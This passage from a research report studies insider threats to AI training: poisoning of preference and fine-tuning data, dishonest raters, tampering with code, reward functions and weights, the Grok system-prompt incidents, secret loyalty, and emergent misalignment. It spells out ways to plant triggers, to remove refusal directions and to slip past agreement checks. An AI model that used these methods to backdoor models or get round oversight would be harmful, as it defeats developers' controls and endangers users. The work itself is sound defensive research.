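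Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) in effect test this explanation in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They tuned Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models on worked examples and then on the same Anthropic preference data, and poisoned the two stages separately and together. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal, 90 in all, made the models comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests, but clean preference training then cut this to almost nothing. Flipping 5% of the preference labels and training through a reward model and PPO also had almost no effect on its own. Combining the two attacks brought the backdoor back in the larger models, but not in the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The poisoned examples had apparently taught the model harmful answers that the poisoned reward model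 could then reward.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the 5% threshold from 2023, and the conflict is unresolved. Rando and Tramèr's main runs also included the poisoned conversations in supervised fine-tuning, which would explain the difference, but they report that their attack works without that step.

DPO needs less help, because the harmful answer is already in the training pair and the model does not have to come up with it. Sanderson and colleagues measured these combinations on the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

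| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs flipped | Triggered harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

One person who can write to both datasets therefore gains much more from the same effort than two people who do not know about each other. When the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, the triggers acted separately, and the later one dominated when both were present. It is also risky to assume a backdoor is gone when a test after one stage does not find it, because clean preference training had only made the backdoor dormant.

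Pathmanathan and colleagues had earlier reported a much larger difference between the methods, with poisoning effective at 0.5% of pairs for DPO and at least 4% for PPO. That comparison is misleading because the 0.5% figure holds only for pairs they selected by training a clean model on all the data and finding the pairs it separated most widely. After five passes, a model with 0.5% of its pairs poisoned scored 3.42 on a five-point harmfulness scale when the pairs were selected this way, but 2.26 when they were random. Random poisoning needed 4% of pairs, close to the PPO figure, to reach a score of 3.43. An ordinary rater cannot select pairs this way, because it requires the whole dataset and a training run. The best pairs also differed from model to model, so someone who knows which model the team is tuning has an advantage.

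Without a trigger, the attack required flipping far more labels. Flipping 25% of the labels in selected pairs had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. This fits the arithmetic above, in which random flips must reach one half before they reverse a preference.

A model trained with DPO can also learn a false preference without acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with 10% poisoned pairs favoured the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of those pairs, but the attack had only limited success in the text they generated. DPO increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, which it can do by making the rejected answer less likely. Even if the preferred answer's own probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still hardly ever produce it.

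By contrast, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison the further the attacker's target lies from the starting model. But the attacker in that proof adds specially constructed pairs to move the model as a whole, and the bound is uninformative when the honest dataset is large. For attacks that flip labels on examples containing a trigger, the experiments are the better guide, and they suggest that DPO is more exposed. The three studies behind this finding all used the same Anthropic data and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the percentages may not hold at a frontier company.

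Results also vary widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models on preference data. In 3% of the pairs, the prompt ended with "What do you think?" and the preferred answer mentioned a brand or a political subject. The average increase in such mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 in Qwen-1.5-14B, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. A less natural trigger, "energy saving mode", raised the increase in mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B from 6 points to 94. For that model, each further percentage point of poisoned data roughly quadrupled the frequency of the brand name. The attack involved rewriting the preferred answers, which is possible for a curator but not normally for a rater.

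When a program assigns the rewards, training needs no human rater, but a data curator can still do harm. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in this kind of training was enough to make a model bypass its safety training when a trigger was present.

### What one rater can do alone

If 200 raters label equal amounts of data, each supplies 0.5% of the labels. Based on Rando and Tramèr's figures, one rater could make the reward model prefer the less safe answer on triggered prompts, but about ten would be needed for the backdoor to persist through PPO.

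A malicious rater working alone still needs prompts that contain the trigger. Such prompts were easy to supply in the Anthropic data, where the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest splitting the two jobs. A malicious prompt writer could then still insert "SUDO", but an honest colleague would rank the answers, and the reward model would learn that the word changes nothing. The split is less useful when the trigger occurs naturally, such as the name of a politician or a company, because a malicious rater can wait for it and rank the answers dishonestly each time. *GREAT* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a class of emotional wording, including phrases absent from the poisoned data, so the rater would not need a fixed string.

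Someone who can write prompts also has some control over the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary users who could only type prompts and vote answers up or down. The user asks the model to flip a coin and state either a true claim or a false one depending on the result, then votes for the false claim whenever it appears. The even chance is useful because votes have little effect on an answer the model already gives every time and cannot reward one it never gives. A few hundred such votes planted invented facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits in models with 7 billion parameters.

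The researchers first measured how much false information preference tuning could implant if an attacker placed the false answers directly in the data. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. One user would supply far less than a tenth of the feedback on a popular product, so the experiment is stronger evidence of what votes can teach a model than of what a single user could achieve at scale.

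An automatic rater that learns from one person's false labels can repeat the errors across many more examples. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that learned from human labels and then labelled data for a model 14 times its size. As the poisoned share of the human labels rose from 5% to 20%, the small model favoured harmful answers more often and the large one became steadily more harmful.

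### Overlapping ratings, agreement and test questions

The usual defence is to give each item to several raters. If three honest raters each pick the good answer 90% of the time, the majority is right on 97% of items. One liar among the three lowers this to 81%, since both of the others now have to be right, and two liars lower it to zero. If 5% of the pool are colluding and the developer assigns items at random, two or more colluders will rate the same item only about 0.7% of the time, whereas they would control 5% of items if each had a single rater.

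Some teams use two raters and discard every pair on which they disagree. This removes most of the poisoned pairs, but it can leave every remaining triggered pair mislabeled. Suppose one rater always lies about triggered prompts and the other is honest but wrong 10% of the time. They agree only when the honest rater makes a mistake, so 90% of the triggered pairs are discarded and the rest all carry the false label, which completely reverses the preference behind the trigger in the surviving data. The attacker can make up for the discarded pairs by supplying ten times as many triggered prompts.

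Teams also calculate how often each rater agrees with the others. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, here one half. Two honest raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, which gives κ = 0.64. Somebody who clicks at random scores about zero, and somebody who flips everything scores −0.64. Both stand out within a few dozen items. A rater who lies only about the 2% of prompts that contain a trigger agrees with honest colleagues 80.7% of the time, and κ is 0.61. Over 1,000 shared items, luck alone moves the agreement rate by about that much.

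Test questions, items with a known answer mixed into the ordinary work, have the same weakness. They catch people who are lazy, confused or indiscriminately hostile. A targeted attacker answers them correctly, because a supervisor who has never heard of the trigger will not have put it in a test. Having trusted staff re-rate some of each person's actual items, and comparing agreement by topic and phrase, helps more. On the triggered items alone, the liar's agreement with honest raters falls from 82% to 18%, and a few dozen of those items would be enough to reveal the drop. The difficulty is knowing which of thousands of topics and phrases to examine.

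All of these checks depend on the developer deciding who rates what. A dishonest contractor can send every copy of an item to the same accomplices, tell staff which items are tests, and write the agreement report. An outsider who broke into the contractor's systems could do much of this too. The developer's main protection is to have people outside the contractor's firm re-rate a random sample.

Developers can also limit the damage without finding the culprit. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores answers by a weighted sum of their features. In this setting, flipping one label shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, by β times the difference between the two answers' features, and this shift stays the same throughout training. If no answer's features have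 a length greater than one, an attacker who needs a total shift of size G must therefore flip at least G/(2β) labels.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a defence on the same fact. The developer assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K labels, and drops the K pairs whose flips would matter most or gives them less weight. The developer doesn't have to guess who is lying, but does have to guess K. The defence also throws away honest ratings of the pairs whose answers differ most, which are often the clearest comparisons in the dataset. Methods designed for random errors are a poor substitute. Fu and colleagues tried one, rDPO, and the attack scored 28.6 against it, compared with 30.0 against ordinary DPO.

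### When raters honestly disagree

Raters acting in good faith can disagree about what counts as harmful, rude or politically slanted. Rando and Tramèr note that agreement was relatively low in the Anthropic data. If honest raters choose the better answer only 70% of the time, two of them agree on 58% of items and κ drops to 0.16, close to the zero expected from someone clicking at random. A supervisor who dismisses everyone with a low κ will lose honest raters who hold minority views and may keep a dishonest rater who is careful.

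An attacker can hide false labels by choosing close calls. When Fu and colleagues flipped labels to make answers less helpful or less truthful, they preferred pairs of similar overall quality, on which a reversed label looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. A rater might also skip inconvenient items without entering any false labels. Agreement statistics do not count skipped ratings, and Fendley and colleagues report that poisoning by deletion has received little study.

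An attacker can corrupt preference data without making any label wrong. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that read images as well as text, in which the attacker makes imperceptible changes to the images and leaves the preference labels valid. Adding raters would not expose the attack, because they would confirm the labels.

Honest, careful raters can also make the same mistake, and their agreement scores will then look excellent. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people consistently preferred models tuned on human preferences, and that the tuning amplified traits the raters rewarded, including sycophancy and a tendency to seek a relationship with the user. The experiment measured short-term ratings and did not test for long-term harm, which is still a reasonable worry. OpenAI did, however, withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025 for being too sycophantic.

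## Harm through direct changes to code, weights and prompts

Curators and raters can influence a model only through the examples and labels it is trained on, and much of the poisoning described so far lost its effect during training. An engineer with write access to the training code, the saved weights or the system prompt can change the model's behavior without touching the data. Direct changes are usually more reliable, but they are also more likely to leave a record with someone's name on it.

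### Training code and settings

A training program repeats one small step many thousands of times:

θ ← θ − ηg,

where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. Hyperparameters are settings such as η that engineers choose before a run starts. To change either the code or the settings, a person needs write access to the code repository, to the job's configuration, or to the machines on which the job runs.

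Changing a single number, such as the learning rate, can ruin a training run. For example, the loss ½hθ² has a single weight θ and is lowest when θ is zero. Its gradient is hθ, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh. With h = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight a tenth of the way to zero at each step. A learning rate of 2.1 overshoots zero and leaves the weight 10% further away each time, so after 50 steps the error is more than a hundred times its original size. Engineers would notice that quickly, but they would have more trouble detecting code that adds a little random noise to the gradient on some steps, because the model would still learn, only worse and less predictably.

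An attacker can also plant a backdoor through code while leaving the data files clean. A few lines in the code that assembles each batch can insert a trigger and substitute the attacker's answer. The poisoned examples then exist only briefly in memory, so a supervisor who reads every file in the dataset will not find them.

Version control, the software that stores each revision of the code, records who changed a line and when. This makes tampering with code easier to trace than a false rating. But engineers often type settings on the command line when they start a job, and someone with rights on the training machines can alter the installed copy of a library without changing the repository. In either case, investigators have only the run's logs and a disappointing model, which can have many innocent causes.

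### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and later sued him over interference with model training. Accounts of the case mix the company's allegations, online rumour and a court ruling, which differ greatly in reliability.

In a notice to all staff on 5 November 2024, ByteDance accused Tian of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs because he resented how his team had allocated resources, according to *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The company also reported him to his university and two industry anti-fraud alliances (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). On 25 November, a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's civil suit seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.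 Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum matched direct losses such as wasted computing power.

Tian denied everything at the time. A ByteDance insider told Chinese media that Tian had blamed another intern and had complained to the police of slander.

Rumours put the damage far above the $1.1 million that ByteDance sued for. Posts online claimed the attack had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost the company millions of dollars, and Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, put a loss of $10 million in the headline. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. It said the interference had affected one research project in its commercial technology team, as Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged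 code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, and that its official projects, live services and large models were unaffected. ByteDance had an obvious interest in making the incident look small, but it would have had little reason to seek only $1.1 million if it had lost $10 million.

聯合新聞網 relayed an unconfirmed Chinese press account that Tian had written destructive code into a shared model. According to the account, the training results fluctuated and the team that investigated could not find the cause. If true, this would be the most instructive part of the case, because it would mean that sabotage had passed for ordinary bad luck.

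The outcome became public in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed Tian about an AI company he had founded. According to *挑战李飞飞*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the court found that he had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and stripped him of all his wages. The payment is one sixteenth of what ByteDance had sought. Tian now admitted that he had acted wrongly, and said he had shut down a program that another intern was running to free computing power for other researchers. *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, drew on the same interview but reported that Tian had thought other people's projects less valuable than his own and wanted the processors for himself. Neither report quotes or dates the judgment.

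The dismissal, the suit and Tian's admission that he stopped a colleague's program are therefore well supported, but the evidence for the ruling is second-hand reports of one article. The reported ruling does not settle whether Tian secretly altered training code. This matters because altered code is harder to notice than a stopped program, and a colleague may spend weeks looking for a mistake of their own. It is also unclear whether the project involved a language model. Tian's best-known research from that period, a prize-winning paper, was about image generation.

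### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a single function scores every answer. It may call a reward model or run a checking program, and an engineer with write access to it has more influence than any rater, who supplies only a share of the labels. Suppose the engineer adds a bonus b to the score of any answer with some chosen feature, such as a favourable mention of a company:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b, if y has the feature.

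Under the formula given earlier for the optimal model, the bonus multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^(b/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148. As with poisoned ratings, the bonus has little effect if the starting model almost never produces the feature.

The change leaves a line in the code that a reviewer can read, but it barely shows in the metrics engineers watch during a run. They usually plot the average reward, which a bonus raises, so the sabotaged run looks slightly better than an unmodified one. If the bonus applies to only 1% of prompts, the average moves by at most 0.005.

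### Checkpoints and adapters

A long training run saves checkpoints at intervals so that engineers can resume it after a crash. Anyone with write access to the storage can overwrite a checkpoint, and the next stage of tuning will start from the replacement. An attacker can also undo safety training without creating a bad model, by pointing the next job or the release at a checkpoint saved before that training. This may take only a change to one file path.

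Storage systems can log who wrote a file and when. A stronger check is the file's digest, a short string computed from its contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. But a digest only helps if somebody recorded the correct value beforehand and checks the file against it before using the file.

A criminal case in Beijing involved deletion, the crudest change to stored files. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer, surnamed Wang, whose department had moved its files to new servers in the summer of 2024. The company had told staff that the department would lose its right to use the old ones. On 3 September, Wang logged in to the old servers with an account that still worked and used administrator rights to delete another department's directory. He then went home, and maintenance staff stopped the command 17 hours later, after it had erased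 89 terabytes, including years of training material and in-house 3D and image models.

Wang said he had believed the files were useless. Prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to run an acquaintance's models on the company's machines, and concluded that he had wanted the space. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. He had shown no wish to harm the models, and Tian said he had no such wish either. Both wanted computing resources that belonged to somebody else, which is probably a more common motive than sabotage in organisations where processors are scarce.

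Adapters allow a change that is harder to notice. The serving software, which runs the finished model for users, adds the adapter to the base weights as it loads them. An insider needs write access to the folder of adapters or to the configuration that lists which ones to load. The base file does not change, so its digest still matches the approved value, and a team that checks only that file will miss the change. Where a company serves different adapters to different customers, an insider could attach a bad one to a single customer's account, and the company's testers would never encounter it. The change leaves an extra file and a line of configuration. An engineer can remove the extra file by merging the adapter, which saves the combined weights as one file, but the merged file has a new digest.

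### Editing weights without training

An engineer can also change the weights by calculation, with no training run. Each large grid of numbers W in a model takes in a list of numbers k, which represents the text so far, and puts out Wk. Suppose that a certain trigger produces the input k\*, and that the output v\* would lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. The engineer replaces W with

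W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / ‖k\*‖².

Multiplying this by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other input k, the output shifts by (v\* − Wk\*) times (k\* · k) / ‖k\*‖², which is zero if k is perpendicular to k\*. The edit therefore changes the response to the trigger and leaves most others alone, as poisoned training does by trial and error, but it changes the weights directly. Real inputs overlap somewhat with k\*, so practical methods add a correction for the inputs that the model commonly sees. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 as a way to rewrite single facts in a model, works like this.

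Other edits need no trigger. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusals in many open chat models depend largely on one direction in the model's internal space. Removing this direction makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. If r is a vector of length one in that direction, replacing a weight matrix W with W − rrᵀW removes the part of W's output that lies along r.

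An insider editing the weights directly needs a readable copy of them, a machine large enough to run the model, and write access to where the company stores the official file. A tuning engineer may have all three, unlike a curator or rater, who normally has none. The edit leaves no dataset, training job or loss curve. The only trace it must leave is a changed file, with the same size and format as before.

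A team that kept a trusted copy of the original weights can learn more by subtracting them from the current ones. In the first edit above, every row of the difference W′ − W is a multiple of the same row, a pattern that ordinary training of all the weights would almost never produce. Merging an adapter leaves a similar but less extreme pattern, so the finding would need an explanation but would not prove sabotage.

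Editing weights works best for narrow changes, such as altering a single fact or removing refusals in general, which an attacker can calculate with a formula. To give the model a complicated disposition, such as helping one person only when no one is likely to notice, an attacker would probably still have to train it.

### The system prompt and Grok

Changing a system prompt takes less skill than changing code or weights, and requires only write access to a text file or configuration page. Version control may record who made the change. Anyone who reads the new prompt can understand it, which is not true of a change to the weights, and users can sometimes get the model to print it.

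In February 2025, a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most disinformation on the social network X, and told it to print all its instructions, according to eWeek. These included an order to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin added that Musk had not been involved.

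The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dates both the users' reports and the reversal to 23 February. The starting date is less certain, but the instruction was probably live for about a week at most, because Babuschkin said that the employee had reacted to negative posts on X, and the current version, Grok 3, had come out only the week before. He also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which would mean that xAI already had a review step in February.

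The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. That day Grok began to answer unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk had promoted. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), which reports that the episode lasted a few hours. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

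Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show and got the same kind of reply. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that somebody had evidently hard-coded the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and these made nearly identical points. She also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake that made the answer come up far more often than intended. This seems right, and it is worrying. Outsiders caught the change within hours because it also affected unrelated questions, much as a badly confined backdoor affects requests without the trigger. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa could have lasted much longer.

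xAI gave its explanation nearly two days after the change. It said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". xAI promised three measures:

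- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could examine every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond when automated systems missed a problem.

Almost everything known about the cause comes from xAI. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out that the company named nobody and did not explain how the change got past review. The company's statement did not directly say that an employee was responsible, although its promise to restrict employees implies it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* speculates that Musk was behind the edit but concedes that there is no proof. The exact wording of the edit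 is also uncertain. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the theory as real and to bring it up even in reply to unrelated queries, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cautions that a chatbot's account of its own instructions is not reliable.

Publishing prompts is an improvement if the published text is the text in use. After another Grok failure in July 2025, xAI quoted a line from the prompt it blamed, and Willison found that the line had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), credited xAI with regularly releasing its full prompts and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were not similarly open about their frontier systems.

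A published prompt also reveals nothing about the weights. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other hidden control. Different search results could also explain the change, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

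None of these incidents required poisoned training examples, but the ByteDance and Grok cases differed in their effects, how they came to light and how they could be repaired. The interference with ByteDance's training run wasted computing power inside the company, and the public heard of it about two months after the dismissal. The edits to Grok's prompt changed the answers a live product gave its users, and people outside xAI noticed before the company explained them. xAI could undo the damage by restoring a few lines of text, while a spoiled training run has to restart from its last good checkpoint.

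### Replacing the approved model

A company may carefully tune, test and approve one model and then serve a different one. Serving software finds a model by a name or a file path. A person who can change that reference, or overwrite the file it points to, can send users to other weights without altering the approved model. The change could apply to all traffic or to a small part of it. It leaves a record in the deployment history, if the company keeps one, and the digest of the served weights will not match that of the approved model.

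Tom Davidson argues in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that directly changing a model's code, weights or prompts may be a much easier way to cause harm than poisoning its training data. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the piece and labels it a rough note. Davidson's main concern is secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or group. He expects a secretly loyal model to become catastrophically dangerous only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

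Davidson sorts companies by how well they protect themselves. Under his Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt, audits the trained model for hidden behaviour, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B drops the record, and Plan C also drops the protection against swapping, leaving only the audit. He suspects that leading companies are at Plan C. An insider there could openly train or prompt a model to be loyal and put it in place of the audited one. Even a good audit would not help, because nobody would have run it on the model that users get.

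The experiments on poisoning support this argument better than the note itself does. A poisoner has to work through the company's one training run, which other people control. Sanderson and colleagues found that later training on clean data can almost disable a backdoor, and in the runs of Pallakonda and colleagues, the success of the same attack varied widely with the random seed alone. Someone who plans to replace the model can train several in private, test them all and deploy the best, with no later training to weaken it.

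Davidson counts a changed prompt as swapping, and by that definition xAI was at Plan C in the spring of 2025. Twice in three months, a prompt change that the company says it never approved reached a live product. These incidents are evidence only about prompts at one young company. Replacing a large model's weights takes more access and preparation, and there is no comparable public case of an insider doing it.

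Replacing the model also has drawbacks for the attacker. Far fewer people can alter a production system than can write training examples, so a contractor who could poison a dataset cannot make the swap. The substitute must also match the approved model's abilities and manner closely enough that users and colleagues do not complain, although this is much easier for an insider who adds an adapter to the approved weights. The next release will remove the substitute unless the insider repeats the swap, whereas developers may train several successive models on the same poisoned data.

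For an attacker, the most serious drawback of replacement is that a simple comparison with the approved file exposes it. Davidson regards replacement as purely an information security problem that better machine-learning methods cannot help solve, and he would give it only about 5% of additional research effort. The obvious remedies are to sign the approved file and require two people to approve a deployment. They do not help if the model was already poisoned when the company approved it, because its digest and signature will be correct.

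An insider could also combine the two kinds of access. Davidson describes an attack in which poisoned training gives a model a secret loyalty that stays dormant until a password appears. An insider later puts the password into the system prompt or the company's code. The weights would match the approved file, and an auditor who did not know the password would probably have seen only normal behaviour. The only visible change would be a short string in the prompt or code, which a reviewer might easily mistake for a product code or a leftover from testing.

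## Harm caused by careless tuning

A tuning engineer can weaken a model's safeguards with accurate data, unaltered code and an approved prompt. The model may perform better on the task it was tuned for, and the damage shows only when someone makes a request that the original model would have refused.

### How harmless examples weaken refusals

The best-known early measurements come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tuned two chat models for a single pass over popular public datasets of ordinary instructions. For the test, they collected 330 harmful instructions covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the models' answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

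| Model | Tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberately harmful tuning works much faster. Tuning on ten openly harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the people in the table's scenario did nothing that a reviewer would object to.

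Some simple calculus explains how this can happen. Let L be the loss on the new examples, and let R be the loss on refusals, meaning harmful requests with a refusal as the target answer. One training step at learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L and so changes R by about

ΔR ≈ −η ∇L · ∇R.

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, R rises and refusals get weaker. This is likely when every target answer in the dataset begins by complying. Because the dataset contains no harmful requests, nothing in L counteracts the rise, and the run looks healthy to the engineer watching L.

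Adding refusals to the training data adds another term, −η‖∇R‖², which always lowers R if the steps are small. Qi and colleagues tried this on the Alpaca run. With 250 safety examples the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original model's rate. They note that the original model learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a few worked examples may not replace. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

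In more recent work, *DataShield* (2026) reports that models still recognise harmful requests after harmless tuning but have become more compliant in general. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) places the damage on the output side, in the mechanism that produces refusals. The two accounts are compatible and would explain why developers can often restore the lost refusals.

Tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), tuning two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on school maths problems substantially reduced their safety, though by less than harmful data did. Li and colleagues also found in their own tests that purely harmless samples can compromise a chat model. A frontier developer would normally run safety training and tests after such tuning, but a hospital or bank that adapts a downloaded model may not.

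Screening the data helps little, because harmless examples can also do damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that the filters that catch harmful examples let harmless ones through. Running the same refusal test before and after tuning is a more direct check. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, since a tuned model can also start refusing things it should answer. A second model grades the replies, because tuning changes how a model words its refusals, and searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help" undercounts them.

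### Tuning on cyber-security data

A security team has good reasons to teach a model about attacks. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) measured how such training affects four open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek R1 8B. Their dataset held 54,928 instructions and answers about malware, phishing and other attacks, with step-by-step descriptions and pseudo-code but no working malicious code. They tested each model before and after tuning with garak, an open-source tool that sends a model known attacks and counts how often it fails. They used 14,395 test cases and averaged the results over five runs.

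Prompt injection, in which text in the input overrides the model's instructions, succeeded against Mistral 7B in 9.1% of tests before tuning and 68.7% after. The table gives Mistral's failure rates on five other groups of tests.

| What the tests try to obtain | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning on reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text and malware | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Slurs, profanity and help with malicious uses | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
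| Strings that exploit other software | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Breakdowns on repeated text and logic puzzles | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
| False claims and invented software packages | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models stayed within four points of Mistral on every figure in the table. These results are surprisingly uniform for models from different developers, given how widely models differed in the poisoning experiments, so the exact numbers need replication. The direction of the effect is better supported, because in an earlier version of the study, which used another testing tool and seven models, Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

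*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) introduced a security dataset that, unlike school maths, was not harmless, but the damage from tuning on it extended well beyond security. Tuning on malware descriptions made the models worse at rejecting false claims. The team's own benchmark would not have revealed this, since the paper reports accuracy of up to 92.50% on the security task after tuning.

The right-hand column shows a remedy. ElZemity and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite every example to add warnings, legal limits and defensive uses while keeping the technical content. Many commercial models refused to do this. Models tuned on the rewritten version failed less often than the originals in most groups, though not on false claims. How the answers presented an attack evidently mattered more than the fact that they described one.

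### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment that used the same flawed code, but with the user asking for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws in the code cannot be the whole cause.

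In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers, which a curator is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

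Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when the grader rewarded wrong answers, so a sign error in a reward function could conceivably cause it. Bad human writing collected by a careless curator is less likely to do so. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that web documents about villains and domination did not reliably produce it either, whereas synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did. Teams that generate their tuning data with another model, as many now do, have more reason to worry.

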